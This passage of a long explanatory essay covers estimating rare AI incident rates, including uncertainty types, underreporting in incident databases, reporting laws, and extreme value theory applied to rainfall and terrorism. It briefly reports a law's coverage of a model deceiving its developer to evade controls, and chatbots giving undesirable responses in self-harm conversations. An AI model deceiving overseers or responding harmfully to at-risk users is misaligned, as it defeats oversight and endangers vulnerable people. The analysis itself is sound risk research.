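| Five or more | 0.5% | 9.8% |

A regulator will most likely see no incidents in the fleet's first year, but the chance of five or more is about 20 times higher than it would be for unrelated agents. This difference would matter a great deal to a government that could cope with one or two incidents but not with ten, although no single firm has any reason to care about it.

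The first incident also raises the probability of a flaw from 10 percent to about 92 percent, and the chance that another given firm will have an incident from 1.09 to 9.2 percent. Howard found the same pattern for nuclear power, where the failure of one plant in a group can significantly raise the probability one must assign to a second failing. If one incident could cause another, that would add further dependence, but here the firms' risks are connected only because nobody knows whether their shared agent has the flaw.

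### What it is worth to find out more

The separation can matter when somebody can postpone or revise a decision. The National Academies review cites Veneziano's result that a decision should depend only on the present mean hazard (the hazard averaged over all the uncertainty) if that mean will stay the same during a project's life. If new information could change the mean, the decision should also account for those possible changes. For example, if the estimated hazard rises above the legal limit after a building is finished, the owner faces a large bill for strengthening it, but if the estimate falls, the owner gains little.

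In the invented country, a quiet year would lower the mean rate from 0.625 to 0.5, one incident would raise it to 0.7, and two would raise it to 0.9. If a regulator bans the agents when the mean goes above 0.8, next year's count has a 14 percent chance of triggering the ban. If everyone knew that the rate was 0.625, the count could not change the estimate and the chance would be zero. A firm deciding whether to rebuild its business around these agents would want to know which situation it was in, and it can't learn that from the 0.625 alone.

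The same reasoning puts a price on research. Suppose a safeguard prevents every severe incident, each incident costs exactly 10 million dollars, and the safeguard costs 6 million a year. Without it the expected loss is 6.25 million a year, so buying it is slightly better. But if the true rate is below 0.6, the purchase wastes money, and the current distribution gives that a 56 percent probability. Somebody who could learn the true rate first would buy the safeguard only when it was worth having, and would save on average

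E[max(0, 6 − 10λ)] ≈ 1.4 million dollars a year

This is the most that research into the rate could be worth for this decision. If the safeguard cost only 1 million dollars a year, the uncertainty about the rate would be the same, but buying the safeguard would be a mistake only if the rate were below 0.1. That is unlikely, and the mistake would be small, so perfect knowledge of the rate would be worth only about 7,000 dollars a year. The width of the interval is therefore a poor guide to whether more research is worthwhile, which depends on whether the interval includes values that would change the decision and whether the answer would arrive in time.

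### Is the distinction real?

The argument so far holds whether or not nature contains true randomness. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance. Uncertainty that seemed aleatory would then have been epistemic, and the line between the two is clear only within a given model.

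In earthquake modeling, for example, one analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as a Poisson process, which makes most of the uncertainty aleatory. Another can model individual faults whose number, position and stress are uncertain, which makes much more of the uncertainty epistemic. According to the National Academies review, both analysts should get about the same total uncertainty and the same mean hazard, because little is known about the faults. But their curves showing epistemic uncertainty, including the median curve, would differ greatly. Decisions based on those curves therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

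Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accepted that the categories are relative. In their account, modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they don't. They still thought the distinction useful, partly because it identifies what research could reduce. Their more important reason was that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other, and an analyst who misclassifies it may miss the dependence. Engineers still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider accurate modelling of both types critical for judging the reliability of a structure or system.

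The dependence between years is the best reason to think that the choice between epistemic uncertainty and event variability is not always arbitrary. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an incident next year at 43 percent. One believes that the rate is fixed but unknown, and describes that uncertainty with a gamma distribution. The other believes that conditions change so much that each year gets a fresh rate, drawn from the same distribution. Their forecasts for one year are identical, but the first gives a decade without incidents a probability of 4.4 percent and the second gives it 0.4 percent. This is a disagreement about the world that a long enough record could settle.

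Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, was more sceptical. He wrote that, at a basic level, "uncertainty is uncertainty", and that dividing it into types is questionable. He preferred to address directly what he saw as the real issues: how to structure a model, assess probabilities, gather information and test how sensitive the results are. He conceded that anything that draws attention to these issues should help. His position is hard to fault in principle, since an analyst who writes down a full joint distribution for all ten years or all 100 firms doesn't need the words "aleatory" and "epistemic". But people usually pass on a single rate, and the labels are a crude way to stop whoever receives it from multiplying it across years or firms as if they were independent.

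Catastrophe modellers have taken a position close to Winkler's. Grossi, who worked at the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, reported in *Sources, Nature, and Impact of Uncertainties on Catastrophe Modeling* (2004) that developers did not necessarily distinguish the two types of uncertainty. They focused on documenting their methods and on not ignoring or double-counting any uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty, Rival Models, and Closure* (Taylor, Murnane and colleagues, 2013) examined two ways of calculating total uncertainty from a sharp distinction between epistemic uncertainty and event variability, one within a single model and the other across a weighted set of rival models. It reported serious contradictions and biases in both. It proposed "robust simulation" instead, in which the analyst starts with a preferred model and then looks for the most divergent rivals that are still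 credible. The criticism doesn't invalidate the law of total variance, which holds for any joint distribution of rates and counts, but the quality of the answer depends on that distribution. If the mild, middle and bad worlds all leave out the same thing, changing their weights can't correct the omission, though a deliberate search for divergent models might. However, robust simulation produces a range of models without weights, so it doesn't give an insurer one probability from which to set a price.

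Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that machine learning researchers use the two words for too many things. "Aleatoric" has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and the uncertainty a model expects to have left after learning its parameters, which are generally different quantities. They suggest starting from a decision and the loss that a bad choice would bring. Uncertainty is then the expected loss from the best available action, and its reducible part is how much that loss would fall, on average, with more data. For the $6 million safeguard, unlimited data on a constant rate would reduce the expected loss by $1.4 million a year. For predicting next year's count with the smallest squared error, the split is again 0.625 irreducible and 0.156 reducible.

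Their critique therefore replaces one separation with a more carefully defined one, and the two coincide in simple models of rates. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that estimates of the split can be very inaccurate when data are scarce, and the figures above have this weakness. The 0.625 assigned to event variability is only the average of the possible rates. The correct value is the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.6, so the statement that event variability makes up "80 percent" of the one-year variance is uncertain.

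Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether probabilities can describe ignorance at all. Beven, Almeida and colleagues (2018), in *Epistemic uncertainties and natural hazard risk assessment*, reviewed practice for floods, earthquakes, volcanic ash and other hazards, and found that analysts too often treat every uncertainty as if it were ultimately aleatory. They define epistemic uncertainties as those that past observations do not determine well. Some have no simple probabilistic form, and a list of possibilities may be incomplete. The second part of the review, by Aspinall, Bates and colleagues, mentions a river catchment in northern England where, for some storms, the estimated outflow exceeded the rainfall recorded by the gauges. No model that conserves water can reproduce this. The gauges may have missed rain or the flow estimates may have been too high, and treating the discrepancy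 as random noise would bias the model.

They also describe how an analyst who uses return periods can always say that a flood larger than he planned for was a rarer event, so "the analyst cannot be wrong". Someone in the invented country who had insisted on a rate of 0.5 severe incidents a year could do the same. If the next four years brought eight, he could call it one-in-a-thousand bad luck. Under the gamma distribution, eight or more incidents have a probability of 3.4 percent, and the more natural conclusion is that the rate was higher than 0.5.

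Cooke (2014) takes the opposing view in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*. He argues that the economist Frank Knight, to whom people often trace the idea of "deep" uncertainty, meant only subjective probability and hoped for a scientific way to measure it. Cooke complains that people now often invoke deep uncertainty to stop anyone from quantifying anything. Aspinall and colleagues partly agree with him. They compare experts' judgements to betting odds and accept that analysts can treat such odds as probabilities.

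Cooke seems right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, since an insurer that sells a policy at some price has in effect accepted a number. But Beven and his co-authors are right that the number leaves out some uncertainty. The gamma distribution for the invented country covers every possible value of a constant rate, though it gives no weight to the possibility that next year's agents will fail in a way no agent has before.

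## What do AI incident records measure?

The estimates so far assume that the invented country's two severe incidents were the only ones it had. In practice, an analyst sees only the incidents that somebody noticed, connected with an AI system and reported. A firm that loses 10 million dollars to a faulty agent may well prefer not to report it.

Let E be the exposure in a year, r the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and q the probability that an incident reaches the record. Then

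expected reports in a year = E × r × q

The yearly incident rate in the earlier sections was λ = E × r, but counting reports measures only the rate of recorded incidents. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each independently has the same chance q of reaching the record, the reports also follow a Poisson process, with the lower rate λq.

Suppose the invented country also records AI incidents of every size, and the number of reports doubles from one year to the next. Any one of the last three rows would explain the increase.

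| | Hours of agent work | Incidents per million hours | Share reported | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 million | 40 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| More use | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Less safe agents | 5 million | 80 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| More reporting | 5 million | 40 | 20% | 200 | 40 |

More reports of the same kind cannot show which of these happened, because the probability of any series of reports depends only on the product of the three factors. A very long record would give a precise estimate of the product but leave the individual factors as uncertain as before. To estimate r, an analyst needs separate information about both exposure and reporting. For this reason, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues both warn against treating raw counts as a measure of risk.

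If the analyst knew that half of the severe incidents in the invented country went unreported, the estimate would double from 0.5 to 1 a year, and the exact interval would move from 0.06–1.8 to 0.12–3.6. If he knew only that q was between a quarter and one, he would have to allow for rates from 0.06 to 7.2 a year. The upper limit would then be about 120 times the lower one, instead of 30. A longer record would reduce the counting error, but the extra factor of four from not knowing q would remain.

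Some types of events are also more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news articles over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms. An exceedance curve drawn from such a database will probably make the typical incident look worse than it is, because many small incidents are missing.

Recent incidents are less likely than older ones to have been recorded, so uncorrected counts would nearly always make the latest months look too safe. In the AI Incident Database, driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) since 2021, the median delay was one day, and about 98 percent appeared within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected for these delays by *nowcasting*, which divides each recent month's count by the share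 of incidents usually recorded in the time that has passed since that month.

Some incidents have no clear date. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. Editors must also choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

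### Two records of driverless cars

In California, researchers have a rare chance to check a public database against a better source. Companies that test driverless cars on the state's roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. For these collisions, q should be close to one, and the reported mileage gives the exposure.

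Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the entries on driverless cars in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the media. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, which means that one accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was still not statistically significant. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

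They also sorted every month into one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using the level and the trend of each series. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, or in 13 of the 85 months, and chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was

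κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The two sources agree poorly partly because they count different things. The state counts collisions in California, including many that no newspaper would cover. The database includes incidents in other states, incidents involving Tesla cars under human supervision, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, which placed those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and the state's series was never in that phase. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 46 percent of months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40.

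Small counts also weaken a correlation. Suppose California had an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists picked 7 percent of them at random. Even then, the expected correlation between the monthly totals would be only 0.42. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that, so the database probably isn't a random sample of collisions, and it clearly can't replace the state's monthly record. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether the database misses the most serious crashes, which journalists are far more likely to cover.

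The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is better evidence that news coverage can mislead. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's record fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the database, the average number of driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the fall in collisions did not appear in the database.

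### Dividing by miles

Mileage data make it possible to estimate a rate of driverless-car incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 such incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, with an exact interval of 1.2 to 2.3. The interval covers only random variation in the count. It doesn't account for the fact that the incidents came from several states and the miles only from California.

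The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat over this period, while the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than greater danger. This evidence is weak because a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time. Dividing reports by miles also gives r × q rather than r, so a fall could mean that the cars became safer, that journalists lost interest in them, or both.

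They concluded that no statistical procedure of this kind was adequate by itself, and proposed that panels of experts declare which phase a type of incident has reached. As a demonstration, they read the database's reports on driverless cars without using the state's data and identified when Waymo and Cruise had entered or left the market. This worked partly because they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they attributed changes in the number of incidents mainly to changes in mileage. The assumption is sensible for driverless cars, but an analyst who makes it can't use the same data to discover that a system has become more dangerous.

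The study also tested whether the monthly counts followed a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, or a negative binomial distribution, which allows *overdispersion* (a variance larger than the mean). When the researchers dated incidents by when they happened, the variance was 1.2 times the mean (0.75 against 0.62), and the negative binomial fitted no better than the Poisson. Elsewhere the paper reports a variance 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently because it counts news reports there, and one event can prompt many reports in the same month.

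The lower ratio doesn't show that driverless-car incidents are independent of each other. If each incident has the same independent chance q of reaching the database, then

variance/mean in the database = 1 + q × (variance/mean of all incidents − 1)

In the example with nine collisions a month, the variance is 25, or 2.8 times the mean. If only 7 percent of collisions reach the database, the variance of the recorded counts is 1.12 times their mean. A highly irregular process can therefore look almost Poisson when the database includes so few of its events.

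### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the miles

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a substitute for exposure: the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, on eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention, then looked for sudden changes in what remained after accounting for both measures.

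The database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose from a low level to a high one in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers also tested how much the ageing of GitHub stars affected the result. The lasting shift came in February 2022 with half-lives of six and 12 months, and in September 2021 with the original 24 months. The shift seems real in that it appears under many choices within this method, but all of those choices use GitHub stars.

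This matters most at the end of the series. When the researchers divided the record into shorter periods, the last eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, more than any earlier period. Yet the adjusted risk was back near its historical average because the stars had grown so quickly. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the stars had grown faster than actual use. The correction for attention has a similar weakness. A month with one standard deviation more searches had 88 percent more incidents, although the effect was not statistically significant. A real wave of deepfakes also makes people search for the word, so the correction may remove part of the harm that the analyst wants to measure.

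### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues counted database entries about chatbots and self-harm, and also tried to estimate the factors separately for the United States. They combined user numbers, market shares and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table compares their estimates with what they found in two public collections.

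| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

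The number of matching OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but most were duplicates or general articles about chatbots. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the chance that a given conversation would be harmful nearly halved. The AI Incident Database had two entries in 2024 for an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations, so q was below one in a million. This is unsurprising, because very few of those conversations lead to an event that a newspaper could report.

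The fall in the harmful share is less certain than it appears in the table. From OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, the researchers inferred that about 60 percent of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025 and about 8 percent by the end of the year. They applied these figures to every company's chatbots. Allowing for rough errors in all the estimates, they put only 59 percent of the weight on growing exposure with falling harm per conversation, and 10 percent on rising harm per conversation. The rest was too unclear to classify.

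### An index of incidents per use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with a commercial interest in whether these risks are insurable. The report's appendix compares growth in incidents from 2023 to 2025 with growth in use.

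The incident index averages four series, with each set to one in 2023 where data for that year exist:

- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, content moderation and reports of child exploitation material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of the same kind of material
- lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI

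The usage index averages the number of people using Google's Gemini, the number using ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and company spending on access to models. Company spending counts twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6 percent of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one series put this figure between 11.2 and 30.9 percent. When two series were left out, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out the public database and the lawsuits, so the incident index relied only on company disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

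Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is rising much faster than incidents. They note that three yearly values can't establish a trend, that several series lack figures for 2023, and that companies have reasons to hide failures. The incident index mixes real harms, legal allegations and misuse that a company stopped. As use grows, media attention tends to raise the database count, while fatigue with routine failures lowers it, and they suspect the second effect is much larger. They expect company disclosures to be biased upward instead, because firms that invest more in detection find more violations.

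Like the incidents per mile, this ratio is an estimate of r × q. Reporting alone could explain the whole fall if the share of incidents reaching these sources had dropped by about four fifths in two years. That seems a large drop, so a real improvement per use probably explains part of the fall. But in the only comparison within one company, the ratio fell by only about 12 percent from 2024 to 2025, as OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8. The appendix also leaves out the size of the losses, which matters most to an insurer. Even if incidents became less likely per use, the total on this index still almost quadrupled.

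### What a duty to report would add

A law that requires companies to report incidents could make q higher and better known. Existing AI laws require reports only for a narrow set of events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of these laws.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for most other cases. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice also asks these providers to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues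 found that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 may therefore produce few reports before then.

California's SB 53 applies to a handful of frontier model developers, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition.

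None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and the EU's rules don't require anyone to combine the reports that different authorities receive. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents specifically. Outside researchers and insurers will therefore still depend largely on news articles, lawsuits and whatever companies choose to disclose. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database from their policyholders' incidents, and that governments require public disclosure of severe incidents.

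A regulator that had every report would still need to know the exposure to calculate a rate per use, which is why California's mileage figures are so valuable. A legal duty to report doesn't make q equal to one, because a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

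A new reporting duty can also make the rate appear to jump. Suppose that only a quarter of severe incidents in the invented country had been recorded, so the true rate was 2 a year and not 0.5. If a new law brings all of them into the record, the apparent return period falls from two years to six months, although the agents are as safe as before. An analyst who fits one rate to the whole record will be wrong about both periods, and one who fits a trend will mistake the change in reporting for a fourfold increase in danger.

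The best protection is to keep the old record going and match it with the new one, event by event. If companies report 40 incidents under the law and ten of them also appear in the public database, the database covers about a quarter of such incidents. The analyst can multiply the database's earlier counts by four if journalists and editors chose incidents in much the same way before the law. The monthly totals that Abraham and colleagues compared don't show this share, because two sources could have the same total without sharing any events. Only the regulator can do the matching as long as the mandatory reports stay confidential.

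## How far can frequent small failures be extrapolated to rare large ones?

The invented country's four years of records contain no billion-dollar AI incident, and they probably wouldn't even if such incidents happened once a century. But the country has had eight incidents with losses of at least 1 million dollars, including the two severe ones. Hydrologists and insurers often face the same problem, and they use the sizes of common events to estimate how often much larger ones occur. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives them a reason to think this can work.

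### Why the largest events follow a few standard patterns

Let S(z) be the chance that a single event exceeds size z. If n events are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds z is

P(largest ≤ z) = (1 − S(z))^n ≈ e^(−nS(z))

For a large z, this depends only on the upper tail of the distribution, so it doesn't matter how typical events behave.

If the tail is exponential, with S(z) = e^(−z), then writing z as ln n + y gives nS(z) = e^(−y), and the probability becomes exp(−e^(−y)) for every large n. This is the *Gumbel distribution*. Ten times as many events raise the typical maximum by only ln 10, or about 2.3 units. If the tail is instead a *power law*, S(z) = z^(−a), each tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by the same factor, and the typical maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/a). When a is 1.4, ten times as many events make the typical maximum about five times as large.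 These maxima follow the Fréchet distribution. If sizes have a fixed upper limit, the maxima cluster near it and usually follow the Weibull distribution.

There are no other possibilities, apart from shifts and changes of scale. The largest loss in a decade is also the largest of ten yearly maxima. If yearly maxima have settled into a stable pattern, the maxima of ten years must therefore have the same pattern on a different scale, and only these three families have that property. The *generalised extreme value* (GEV) distribution combines them in one formula:

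P(largest ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale, and ξ is the *shape parameter*. The distribution is Fréchet when ξ is positive, Weibull when ξ is negative, and Gumbel in the limit as ξ approaches zero.

Yearly maxima waste data, because a year with three huge storms contributes only the largest. The alternative is to use every event above a high threshold u. The same mathematics then gives the *generalised Pareto distribution* for the excess y over the threshold:

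P(size > u + y, given size > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

If ξ is positive and y is large, this is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. Extreme value theory therefore includes power laws as one case.

The theory describes a limit as the threshold u rises, but it doesn't specify how high u must be. Raising u makes the formula more likely to fit but leaves fewer events to estimate from. The theory also assumes that the events are at most weakly dependent and that their distribution stays the same over time.

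### What the shape parameter does

Suppose the threshold and σ are both 10 million dollars. The table shows the loss that only one in 1,000 events above the threshold exceeds. The last column shows how rare a loss of 241 million dollars is under each shape.

| Shape ξ | One-in-1,000 loss (dollars) | Events above the threshold that exceed 241 million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 47 million | none, since no loss can exceed 60 million |
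| 0 | 79 million | 1 in 11 billion |
| 0.1 | 110 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| 0.2 | 159 million | 1 in 5,700 |
| 0.3 | 241 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 381 million | 1 in 340 |

Increasing ξ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the one-in-1,000 loss by half and makes a loss of 241 million more than five times as frequent. Analysts can rarely tell such values apart using real records. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) estimated ξ as 0.24, with a standard error of 0.20, from 35 yearly rainfall maxima in San Juan, Puerto Rico. A 95 percent interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.63, which is wider than the range of ξ values in the table.

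The invented country has even less data. It has had two incidents a year of at least 1 million dollars, and a quarter of them reached 10 million. If sizes follow a power law, each further tenfold increase in size also divides the frequency by four, so billion-dollar incidents happen 2 × (1/4)³ times a year, or about once in 32 years. The exponent is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. If the analyst also estimates 0.6 from all eight loss sizes, the exact 95 percent interval for the exponent is 0.26 to 1.08. The return period of a billion-dollar incident could then be anywhere from three to about 900 years, even if the rate of two incidents a year were known exactly.

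Missing reports would also change the estimate. If journalists missed half of the incidents between 1 and 10 million dollars, then only one incident in seven reached 10 million, and the return period rises from 32 years to 98. A power law with an exponent below one also has an infinite average loss, which can't be right for a country with finite wealth. The line must therefore bend downward somewhere, but eight incidents are too few to locate the bend.

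### Rainfall in Venezuela

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela. According to Coles and Pericchi's *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (2003), this was almost three times the previous record, and the disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. Earlier analyses of rainfall there had given no particular cause for concern.

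Those analyses used the Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero. Many hydrologists used it by habit, partly because the maxima of many familiar distributions converge to it. Sisson and colleagues compared this approach with several others, using only data from before the disaster.

| Method | Return period of the 1999 rainfall |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting parameters | 17.6 million years |
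| Gumbel, averaged over possible parameters | 2.17 million years |
| GEV, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 years |
| GEV, averaged over possible parameters | 660 years |
| Daily data, same distribution all year, averaged | 260 years |
| Daily data, two seasons, averaged | 130 years |

Estimating ξ from the data shortened the return period by a factor of about 4,000, far more than any other step. The Gumbel analysis looked precise because it fixed ξ at zero, which left out the most important uncertainty.

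Averaging over the parameters shortened it by a further factor of 6.5. This averaging gives the predictive probability from the earlier sections, applied to the tail. Suppose the shape ξ in the table is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A loss of 241 million has a probability of 1 in 5,700 under the middle value, but the average of the three probabilities is about 1 in 2,500, because the heaviest tail contributes most of it. An analyst who uses only the best-fitting shape will therefore usually underestimate the chance of a record-breaking event.

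The last two steps came from using more of the data. Daily records had been available since 1961, and the coast has a wet and a dry season with different extremes. Coles and Pericchi developed the two-season model and estimated from the data when each season began. Under this model, the event has a return period of 130 years, or about a one-in-three chance of occurring in 50 years. When Sisson and colleagues also treated the number of seasons as unknown, the result hardly changed.

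The same correction worked for Lago de Managua in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch in 1998 produced more than twice the previous record volume of water. The estimated return period fell from about 824,000 years with a best-fitting Gumbel to 311 years with an averaged GEV. The Gumbel had fitted the lake's record badly in an earlier analysis, which deleted the smaller observations until the fit was acceptable.

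These results are persuasive evidence against the Gumbel, but weaker evidence that the final figures are right. The analysts chose their models after the disasters, and two of their three sites had suffered a famous one. Any method that gives heavier tails will look good at such sites. A fairer test would apply the method to many stations and count how often rainfall exceeded the predicted levels. Overestimating is also a problem, because engineers can't build every drain for a metre of rain. For San Juan, the averaged GEV puts the 1,000-year daily rainfall at 1.4 metres, compared with 0.31 metres for the best-fitting Gumbel, and Sisson and colleagues report that hydrologists objected to such figures as physically unrealistic.

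The records also lacked a rainfall measurement for the day after the extreme rain, because the rain had broken the measuring equipment. AI incident databases could have the same kind of gap.

### An attack the size of 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier or should have been expected from the record of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. In their data, the attack on New York killed 2,749 people and the next largest attack killed about 500. They excluded the New York attack from the data they fitted so that it could not influence the estimate.

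Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law to terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people. The chance that such an attack kills more than x people falls roughly as x^(−1.4), so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. This corresponds to a shape parameter of about 0.7, which means a very heavy tail. They measured the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, in which they drew a new sample of the same size from the recorded attacks, with replacement, refitted the curve, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one in New York on September 11, 2001. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. In the simplest version, each deadly attack had a 0.000027 chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number that large is 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 percent.

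They then repeated the calculation with two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Statistical tests did not show which of the three fitted best.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, attacks with ten or more deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen anew for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
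| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The bootstrap intervals show how much each estimate would vary with a different historical sample if its model were correct, but they don't cover the chance that the model is wrong. The highest estimate in the table is three times the lowest, and the intervals for the log-normal and the simpler power law don't overlap. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the models because an average could hide these differences between the models and give a falsely precise interval.

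They concluded that the chance was 11 to 35 percent and that the attack was not a statistical outlier. The second conclusion is much better supported than the first, because every model puts the chance well above 1 percent. The range is probably too narrow. Restricting the analysis to international attacks, which make up 12 percent of the data, raised the estimate to 48 percent. The full dataset includes those attacks, so the chance for all attacks can't be lower than the chance for international ones, and at least one of these fits must be wrong. Fitting a separate tail for each type of weapon gave a total of 56 percent.

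Clauset and Woodard also had to assume how many deadly attacks would occur from 2012 to 2021. The yearly number had ranged from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, so they used three scenarios.

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of tail model does. The forecast also assumes that the distribution of attack sizes stays the same, which the forecasters thought unlikely in the long run.

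*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) pointed out that someone forecasting from history alone in 1864 would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were assassinated. The rule of three would have given a better warning. After 75 years without a killing, it gives an upper limit of 0.04 killings a year, or 1.6 in 40 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more in 40 years is about a fifth.

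### Forecasting a language model's worst response

Developers of language models have a similar problem, since they may test a model on a few thousand queries before the public sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

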